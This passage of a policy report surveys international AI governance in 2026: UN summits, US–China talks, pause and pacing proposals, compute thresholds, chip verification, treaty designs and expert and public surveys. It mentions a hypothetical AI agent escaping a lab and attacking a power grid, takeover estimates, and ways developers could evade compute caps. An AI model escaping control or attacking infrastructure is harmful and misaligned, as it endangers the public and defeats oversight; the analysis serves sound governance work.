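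At Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks. It would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage these things alone. Gill had said beforehand that it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. It was meant to help countries build their own safety systems and make those systems compatible. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the work will fall to his successor.

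The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the call urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity, and participants suggested shared regional pools of chips. Guterres wants a fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reported that the call was not binding and named no donors, and that it was unclear which governments would formally support it. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

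Britain will chair the G20, which includes both the United States and China, in 2027 and wants to put AI high on the agenda. On 12 November it announced closer cooperation with Norway on AI security and international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal when it came out, but they have begun talks. Senior officials from the two countries met on 20 September 2026 and pledged further discussions on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met a few days later. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence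 Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

The two governments are the only parties. They have promised to talk, but neither has accepted limits on its AI development or inspections by the other. In November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a peace declaration at a summit in Shenzhen. Head Topics described the declaration as symbolic, with no arms control deal. The leaders are unlikely to agree soon on limits to software when they cannot yet agree on weapons that their governments have counted and inspected for decades.

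An incident channel can still be useful. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for their leaders to use in emergencies. In 1972 the two countries agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters between their navies, and commanders followed them reasonably well through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Neither arrangement required inspectors or trust. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick and credible explanation might stop the Chinese government from treating it as a deliberate attack. The channel would not prevent the escape, and it would work only if the company noticed the problem and told its government in time.

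### Rivalry

Many observers doubt that talks between Washington and Beijing can lead to more than this. An AFP story, republished by Head Topics as *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*, called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the two countries compete for the lead. Gill and Renata Dwan point out that neither power supported earlier central safety initiatives. Each government also has to consider that the other might sign an agreement and cheat, which would be harder to detect with AI than with missile silos.

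Supporters of cooperation reply that rivals can still share an interest. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies when they drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither Washington nor Beijing would gain if terrorists obtained a pathogen or if an AI system escaped everyone's control. The research on races described earlier partly supports this view, since two sides that can quickly observe each other's decisions may both hold back. But it also shows that they keep racing if trust is low enough or if each thinks the risk is small. The nuclear treaty was easier in one respect, because it mostly restricted other countries, while an agreement on frontier AI would restrict the United States and China, the two countries that would have to enforce it.

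Some kinds of agreement between the United States and China are much more likely than others. The two countries could share warnings about criminal misuse without slowing their own laboratories. They could also agree to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of those decisions. To agree on a joint limit on the most capable models, each side would need to be far more confident that it could detect cheating by the other.

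### The countries without frontier developers

Poorer countries have a different complaint, which is that the models come from a few places but can do damage anywhere. Gill cited the World Development Report 2026, which counted 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. At Bridgetown, the Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. She agreed that a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency. Such a switch would protect Barbadian users from a faulty product they had bought, but would not stop an attack from a model running on computers abroad.

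Supporters of small clubs argue that they move faster and that a rule accepted by the few countries with frontier developers would protect everyone else too. This may be true of catastrophic risk, but such a club could also set the terms on which other countries get access to AI. A government that had no part in making the rules might host a developer that wanted to avoid them. The ozone treaty overcame a similar problem by paying poorer countries' costs, and the IAEA did so by helping countries with nuclear power. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that promises to share the gains from AI are more likely to be accepted and kept if they are made before the gains arrive. They mention a proposal that AI companies commit in advance to donating all profits above a certain level. The fund proposed by Guterres would be a modest start if it attracted contributions.

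Wider participation can also draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Many governments care more about access, jobs and languages than about loss of control, as the declaration in India showed. Those are reasonable priorities for a country with few AI systems of its own. A universal forum will therefore probably produce a broad agenda, and strict safety rules may have to come from somewhere else.

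### Declarations without enforcement

None of the summit declarations since 2023 gives anyone the power to inspect a laboratory, fine a company or halt a project. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the search for a global agreement is a distraction. In *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, a news agency report published by cash.ch, he says that governments have lost control of companies, not of a technology, and that negotiating an agreement would take years while those companies carried on. He argues that the EU and the United States could act at once by enforcing existing European rules and laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

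The slow pace of talks on autonomous weapons supports Spielkamp's view. Diplomats have held these talks in Geneva since 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended them to 2028. If negotiations on frontier AI took as long, they would still be going on in 2040.

Defenders of declarations say that binding rules often begin with them, as the limits on ozone-destroying chemicals did. Declarations can also give officials common definitions and contacts, and give campaigners a promise to hold governments to. But many declarations never lead to binding rules, and the ozone negotiators had scientific evidence of a growing hole over Antarctica and an industry that was ready to change. The 2026 declarations will be better judged by whether developers give evaluators the access they promised in Paris, and whether any government makes that access a legal condition of doing business.

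Spielkamp's proposal allows governments to pursue both domestic enforcement and an international agreement, because the EU can enforce its own law while its diplomats negotiate. Domestic enforcement would probably make an agreement easier to reach, since a government that already inspects its own developers has less to lose by asking others to do the same. But national law cannot reach a developer that never sells in the country or a military project that another government protects.

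## Limits on AI development and whether they can be verified

Some researchers and campaigners want governments to cap or halt development of the most capable AI. None of the summit declarations included such a limit. It would have to bind rivals that expect each other to cheat, so it would depend on verifying that each side complies.

### Calls to prohibit, pause or pace

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. Development would stay banned until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (quoted in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The statement included no plan for enforcing the ban.

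Pacing, a milder idea than a full pause, gave its name to the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes it as choosing how fast AI develops and slowing down if faster progress would overwhelm institutions. Leicht thinks a full pause would be a mistake because development might resume later in worse conditions, but he also complains that nobody knows how to put pacing into effect.

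Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three public lectures on the subject in November 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he stressed that any such number is subjective. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, oversight and risk management to stop later, when stopping would matter most. He discussed steps ranging from transparency and shared safety standards to international coordination.

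Slowing down would mean redirecting work as well as delaying it. In the proposal, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), companies would pause research on better algorithms for frontier models and work on security and on making AI act as intended. Security matters because thieves could steal a dangerous model from a company that has paused. The company would then be in a close race with a less careful rival and could no longer safely wait.

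Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also favours pacing, but in an essay of 30 November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes this passage and disagrees. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. The dispute is largely about time, because Lifland thinks it will take many years to make superintelligence safe, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

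Proposals to slow AI development differ widely. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, are prepared for a halt lasting decades. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a joint American and Chinese slowdown, called Plan A, in which only 8% of Americans would still be in paid work by the mid-2030s. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes this slowdown as one that would feel faster than any period in human history.

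### Why chips are the point of control

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies three properties that make computing power easier to govern. Large training runs are detectable because they need buildings full of equipment and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because a government can stop a buyer from getting them. Computing power is quantifiable, so a rule can set a numerical threshold.

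Only a few firms make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of those used for AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict sales of AI chips to China.

Much of the verification that export controls depend on is still missing. The controls work only if officials can find out who uses a chip after its sale, spot smuggling through third countries, and stop a banned buyer from renting the same chips over the internet. Ansari points out that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Laws with compute thresholds have a similar gap because they rely on figures that developers report themselves, and neither the European Union nor the United States has an independent technical way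 to check those figures.

### Compute thresholds

A training run at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at its peak, but it spends part of a training run waiting for data. If it averages 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.

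Most treaty proposals set lower compute thresholds than laws do. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) compare several in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested a threshold of 10^21 FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10^23, Trager and colleagues 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI 10^25.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100 chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
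| 10^26 | California's law | 29,000 |
| 10^25 | EU law; PauseAI's proposal | 2,900 |
| 10^24 | Trager and colleagues' proposal; cap in the MIRI agreement | 290 |
| 10^23 | Bilge's proposal | 29 |
| 10^21 | Miotti and Wasil's proposal | 1, for 29 days |

Lower caps are much harder to police. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 a chip, the 29,000 chips would cost around $900 million, and very few organisations could buy them unnoticed. The 290 chips would cost about $9 million, which many universities and companies could afford.

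More efficient algorithms make the problem worse every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 290 chips to train today would need fewer than 16 in under three years, and one that takes 29,000 chips would need fewer than 16 in under seven. A sudden advance can reduce it even faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. A threshold therefore has to keep falling to restrict the same capabilities, and it would eventually cover ordinary home computers.

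Developers can also use computation after the original training run to fine-tune a model, train a smaller one on its outputs, or let it reason for longer. Once a model could cause a catastrophe through ordinary use, a cap on new training would no longer help, and governments would have to control who runs it. Scher and colleagues give this as a reason to stop early, because controls on use would be far more intrusive.

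Distributed training is another way around a threshold. A developer could split 290 chips into 19 groups of no more than 16 and connect them over the internet. Training would be slower, because the groups would have to exchange large amounts of data, but no single site would look unusual.

Given these weaknesses, many researchers treat a compute threshold only as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to revise thresholds yearly or every couple of months. A treaty that caps development has to rely on the threshold much more heavily, because the treaty would prohibit every model above it without waiting for tests.

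### Three treaty designs

The three designs below differ mainly in whether development above the threshold may continue. Scholefield and colleagues proposed the conditional treaty, and Scher and colleagues proposed the agreement led by the United States and China. The third is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

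| | Conditional treaty | US–China agreement | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers oversight | Training above a compute threshold | Training above 10^22 FLOP | Training above 10^22 FLOP |
| Limit | A pause if the risk is unacceptable | No training above 10^24 FLOP | The same, and no further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP |
| Inspectors | A network of AI safety institutes | The coalition's inspectors, alongside independent checks by the two leading powers | A new International Superintelligence Agency |
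| Sanctions | An order to pause | Diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, then other means of disruption | Economic sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort |

The conditional treaty would require the least of governments. Developers could train very capable models if they passed audits of the models and of their own information security and management. The treaty could use existing safety institutes, though these would need legal powers they now lack.

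Its weakness is that it relies on tests that cannot certify a model as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti wants tests that would plainly justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil think the developer should have to provide evidence of safety. An inconclusive test would allow development to continue under Righetti's approach and stop it under theirs.

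The two MIRI-linked designs avoid this difficulty by banning all training above 10^24 FLOP, apart from approved exceptions. Many current models exceed that limit, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using such models, and the coalition would exempt safe specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

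Both designs also restrict research, since a cap on chips alone would let progress continue through better algorithms. The draft treaty's restrictions cover new training methods, more efficient AI chips, training spread over many sites, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but consider it unavoidable in this case.

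The US–China agreement would start with those two countries as the only members of its executive council, which would keep decisions quick but give other states little say. The draft treaty has a council of 15, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. No member could veto an inspection, so eight votes could send inspectors into an American or Chinese laboratory. Neither government has accepted anything like this for its nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it would have lost its veto over punishments.

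The draft treaty is designed to be difficult to leave. A withdrawing state would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other members could still use force against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions under which the restrictions might end for everyone. These include a research field with years of success in controlling AI, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project to develop superintelligence.

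### How inspectors could check

Ansari describes 20 hardware-level mechanisms and rates how ready each is, from those governments could deploy now to those that are still speculative. The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are among the least developed.

**Chip registries** need no new technology. Under the draft treaty, every state would have 120 days to list its clusters of more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, with the location and serial numbers. Each state would update its list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

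Finding the chips already in circulation is the hard part. If a country owned a million chips and hid 1% of them, those 10,000 could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in three days. Scher and colleagues don't expect rivals to believe voluntary declarations, so they would have police and intelligence agencies examine sales records, electricity use and other evidence to find hidden chips.

Cloud companies already track customers' chip usage for billing. In one set of tests, software that examined power use and network traffic recognised AI training 95% of the time. The customers in those tests were not trying to hide their activity, and no one has systematically tested such software against a developer that disguises its work. Billing records also do not cover chips that a government keeps in its own buildings.

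**Site inspection** is the most familiar method from nuclear and chemical arms control. The draft treaty would allow inspectors to stay permanently at declared data centres and to visit suspected sites at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in each country. They could search vehicles leaving a suspected site during those 24 hours, since one lorry could carry away 290 chips in about 37 servers.

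Power and satellite monitoring can already find large data centres. If each chip accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 29,000 chips draw about 40 megawatts, and a satellite with an infrared camera may detect the heat. But 290 chips draw only 0.4 megawatts, about as much as a large office building. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, a 2022 language model whose training drew an average of about 150 kilowatts. Monitors also cannot tell from electricity use whether a data centre is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as weather forecasting, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

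With **on-chip metering**, a chip would count its own operations and stop when it reached a licensed limit. One design scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Even 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each would be exposed to tampering. Another design puts one supervising processor inside a sealed case, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option would adapt the performance counters that chips already have, but these are meant for debugging, and an owner could probably interfere with them.

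There is no working meter of the kind a treaty needs. Ansari cites an estimate that developing one would take 18 months to four years and that enough of the new chips would come into use four years after that, for a total of about five and a half to eight years. If algorithms kept improving at their past rate, a training run that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 70 after five and a half years and four or five after eight.

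**Proofs of training** would let a developer show how it trained a model without revealing its secrets. In one approach, the developer saves snapshots of the model during training, and an inspector reruns randomly chosen stretches to check whether the declared data and code lead from one snapshot to the next. This could expose a false declaration but would not detect a run the developer never declared, so inspectors would still need a reliable registry of chips. Ansari places cryptographic versions of these proofs among the least mature mechanisms.

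**Whistleblowers** could reveal violations that instruments cannot detect. The draft treaty would cancel secrecy agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and would offer asylum to informants and their families. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which helps this approach and also makes it possible for inspectors to monitor the employment and whereabouts of former AI researchers, as the draft proposes. Many of these researchers would reasonably regard such monitoring as an intrusion on their freedom.

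The historical record is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspections, and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its true scale only when one of its directors defected in 1989, after the cheating had gone on for well over a decade.

Even with the gaps in the technology, a halt could be verified by a crude method. Under the draft treaty, if inspectors cannot tell whether chips are training a prohibited model, the owner must switch them off, and it is fairly easy to check that a data centre is off. Better instruments would mainly allow more chips to keep running safe applications under an agreement. Ansari also argues that governments should not demand tamper-proof hardware, because it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear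 inspectors use, provided other states acted on that evidence.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would sabotage a rival that was approaching superintelligence, because success could give the rival lasting dominance and failure could endanger everyone. It would begin with covert action or cyberattacks and, if those failed, might strike data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argued that the great powers are already in roughly this position.

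An advantage of the idea is that it requires neither trust nor an international agency. It could also make a treaty more attractive, since states that fear sabotage have a reason to let inspectors confirm that no attack is necessary. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted governments to make the threats clear in advance so that states would be less likely to misjudge them.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, disputed the comparison with nuclear deterrence in a 2025 commentary. There are good reasons to doubt the comparison. Nuclear deterrence works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation is almost certain to devastate the attacker. But AI progress is gradual and mostly hidden, so states may disagree about when a rival has gone too far. Sabotage might delay a project by only a few months if the project had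 copies of its models and spare chips elsewhere. A state that expected sabotage would have reason to disperse or bury its data centres, which would make verification harder. An attack on a nuclear power's territory could also start the kind of war the strategy is meant to prevent.

The draft treaty would turn a version of this threat into law. Members could use cyberattacks or military force against a project to build superintelligence, inside or outside the treaty, if the evidence was credible and the response necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression, but states outside the treaty would not be bound by that promise. The draft justifies these attacks as self-defence under the UN Charter, but many international lawyers reject that justification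 when no armed attack is imminent.

### Benefits, authoritarian states and cheats

The first drawback of a halt is losing the good that more advanced AI might do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Supporters of a slowdown reply that people have barely begun to use existing models. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that developers could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while everyone kept using today's. Continued use would reduce the loss but not remove it, because current models may never cure the diseases Amodei has in mind.

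The case for a halt depends on how long it lasts, how much risk it removes and how many deaths AI would prevent, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of these deaths, each year's delay would mean 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. A 10% chance of human extinction, the figure Scher and colleagues use, amounts to an expected loss of about 800 million people now alive. A halt that removed the whole risk would then prevent more deaths than it caused if it lasted less than about 27 years. If it removed only half the risk, the limit would be about 13 years. If the risk were 1% and the halt removed all of it, the limit would be under three years. Counting future generations would favour a much longer halt. A short pause is therefore easier to defend than one of several decades, unless the risk is high or the benefits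 of AI are much smaller than Amodei expects.

Amodei also worries that holding back would leave AI to authoritarian powers. This is a strong objection to a halt by one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement that also bound China would avoid the problem at first, but without worldwide enforcement, developers in other countries would probably catch up within a couple of years.

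A halt could also make governments more authoritarian, because it would centralize control of computing power and place researchers under surveillance. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but argue that the alternative is worse, since between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. Their comparison holds only if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. If it is far away, the surveillance would reduce freedom now to protect against a distant threat.

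The objection that a halt rewards cheats depends on how much a small violation would achieve. A state that hid 290 chips could break a 10^24 cap, but a model it trained from scratch would probably be weaker than those already on sale. To overtake those models with current methods, it would need to hide tens of thousands of chips, which is much harder. Inspectors would therefore struggle to enforce a low cap exactly, but it gives them a wide margin of error for catching the violations that matter most.

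Secret progress in algorithms could erase that margin, which is why the MIRI designs restrict research. Further training of models that are already powerful could also erase it. A cluster of 16 chips, just small enough to escape registration under the draft treaty, would reach the treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP for such training in about six months. A stolen model could also give a cheat a much better starting point. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing models from American companies.

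Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to choose between tolerating a suspected secret project and abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Destroying the world's AI chips would make that choice less urgent, since anyone who broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. But it would end most of the uses of AI that the agreement is meant to preserve.

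No government of a country with leading AI developers has yet asked for a halt, and President Trump opposes even pacing development. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for at least "building the brakes", so that governments could restrain development if stronger evidence of danger appeared. Scher and colleagues similarly propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Work on chip meters could begin before anyone agrees on whether they will be needed. A government that put off this work until it wanted a halt would have to rely for years on inspectors, informants and shutting off power.

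## Expert surveys, public opinion and simulation exercises

Governments are more likely to restrain AI development if specialists advise it and voters will accept it. Researchers have surveyed both groups about the dangers of AI and who should deal with them. Others have run games in which players act out an AI race or crisis, to see where cooperation breaks down.

### The 2026 Delphi study

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries, in three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited experts by emailing researchers and conference attendees, asking participants to suggest colleagues, approaching professional networks, and publishing a self-nomination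 form. Each expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. Only 20% of the 826 people invited by email or through a colleague completed the survey. Of the panel, 79% came from Europe or North America, and 214 members took part in all three rounds.

The experts considered 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and toxic content to weapons, environmental harm and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Each expert rated severity only for risks in fields they knew, so 34 were eligible to rate environmental harm and 163 to rate lack of transparency in AI systems. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. A risk's "catastrophic probability" is the average share of points given to the catastrophic level.

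An outcome could count as catastrophic by meeting any of ten criteria, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so a similar disaster would qualify by its cost alone. A 10% probability of catastrophe therefore does not mean a 10% chance of a million deaths.

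The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
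| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI acting against human goals | 17% | 9% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

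Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations vague because they feared that a specific budget or policy would sway the answers. One expert may have pictured licensing and another voluntary testing. The results suggest that specialists expect affordable measures to help but not to be enough, but they don't show which measures to choose. The large fall in the estimate for competition, from 17% to 7%, is hard to reconcile with economic models of AI races, in which modest measures often do little. The fall may be large partly because a high estimate has more room to drop.

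The experts also did not estimate the combined chance of a catastrophe, and adding up the individual probabilities would not give it, because it depends on how the risks are related. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If all 18 always occurred together, it would be 10%.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact figures. Psychologists have found that people who divide probability among several categories tend to assign some to each, and an expert with no opinion who split the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%. This tendency may help explain why even AI that works less well for some groups than for others received more than 5% for catastrophe after mitigation. The averages also hide sharp disagreement about how likely the worst outcomes are.

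Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments gave much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for far larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people. The researchers consider their results consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, which is a loose check on an estimate of 20%.

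When all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of their lists. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, followed by concentration of power (24%) and large-scale disinformation and influence (22%). Specialists in AI risk evidently do not share a single priority, and many worry about politics as much as about losing control of AI.

### Whom the experts hold responsible

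The panel agreed more about who should act. For most risks, the typical expert gave developers of general-purpose AI a responsibility score of 4 or 5 out of 5, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies the same. The experts considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but assigned them only minimal to moderate responsibility. One panellist dissented, arguing that knife makers would end up making blunt knives if they were held more responsible for stabbings than the people who commit them.

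The experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to companies that supply computing power or data, yet proposals to verify limits on AI development would place many of their controls on those suppliers' chips and data centres. These positions are compatible because a supplier can be a convenient place to check compliance without being to blame for the danger. But the survey combined who could act, who should act and who contributes to the harm in one score, so it offers general support for regulating developers but little guidance on who should pay damages.

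An earlier survey asked about specific company practices. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks, should do. For each of these five measures, 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies should:

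- assess the risks before deployment;
- test models for dangerous capabilities;
- let third parties audit their models;
- restrict unsafe uses;
- have testers attack the models to find weaknesses.

Leading developers now do most of this to some extent, and EU law requires risk assessment and adversarial testing for the most capable models. Adoption of independent audits has been slower, and Illinois will not require them until 2028. The questions probably contributed to the near-unanimity, because it is easier to agree that a company should run a test than to agree on what must happen if the result is unclear.

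### Public support for safety rules

Most Americans want AI to develop more cautiously. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published for the AP-NORC polling centre, reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that about eight in ten also called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, but only about half said so of promoting innovation.

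Most voters still favor caution on AI when pollsters mention a drawback. In December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The following May, 80% prioritized protecting the public interest, while 19% prioritized promoting innovation, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026).

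Extinction is only one of the AI risks that worry Americans. In an October 2026 poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, a large share for such an extreme outcome. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%) or leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters in another poll that month opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

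Some questions make opinion look simpler than it is. Rowland, in *Most Americans Want Government To Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, reported an April 2025 poll in which 64% of voters wanted regulation. That total combined two answers, each of which tied a belief to a policy:

- AI threatens humanity and the federal government must regulate the industry (33%);
- AI will eliminate many jobs but does not threaten humanity, and the federal government must regulate the industry (31%).

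No answer suited voters who wanted regulation because of fraud or privacy, or voters who feared for humanity but distrusted the federal government.

Campaign groups also commission polls. Demand Progress, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws, paid for one in December 2025. It found that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to fight such attempts, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Such polls may be accurate, but the sponsor chooses the questions and decides whether to publish the answers.

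### Support for a regulator, and for paying the cost

Agreement largely disappears when pollsters ask who should oversee AI. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. In May, when voters could assign "a great deal" of responsibility to several bodies, 54% assigned it to the industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. A politician could cite the May result as majority support for federal regulation, though only about a third of voters had chosen Congress or the president when limited to one overseer.

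In January 2026, 63% of voters lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), yet in May 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Disliking AI does not always go with wanting regulation. In the October poll, adults under 30 were more likely than those over 40 to call AI bad for society, but in May voters under 30 were less likely than the oldest voters to call regulation urgent.

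Neither political party has clearly won the public's trust on AI. Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported that when voters had to choose between the parties in April 2026, 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would. That summer, 51% of people rejected both parties' AI policies when Pew Research Center (2026) gave them that option.

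Public support for international bodies is even weaker. In May, 51% of American voters wanted their country to coordinate AI regulation with others and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it. Support would probably have been lower if the question had mentioned foreign inspectors in American laboratories.

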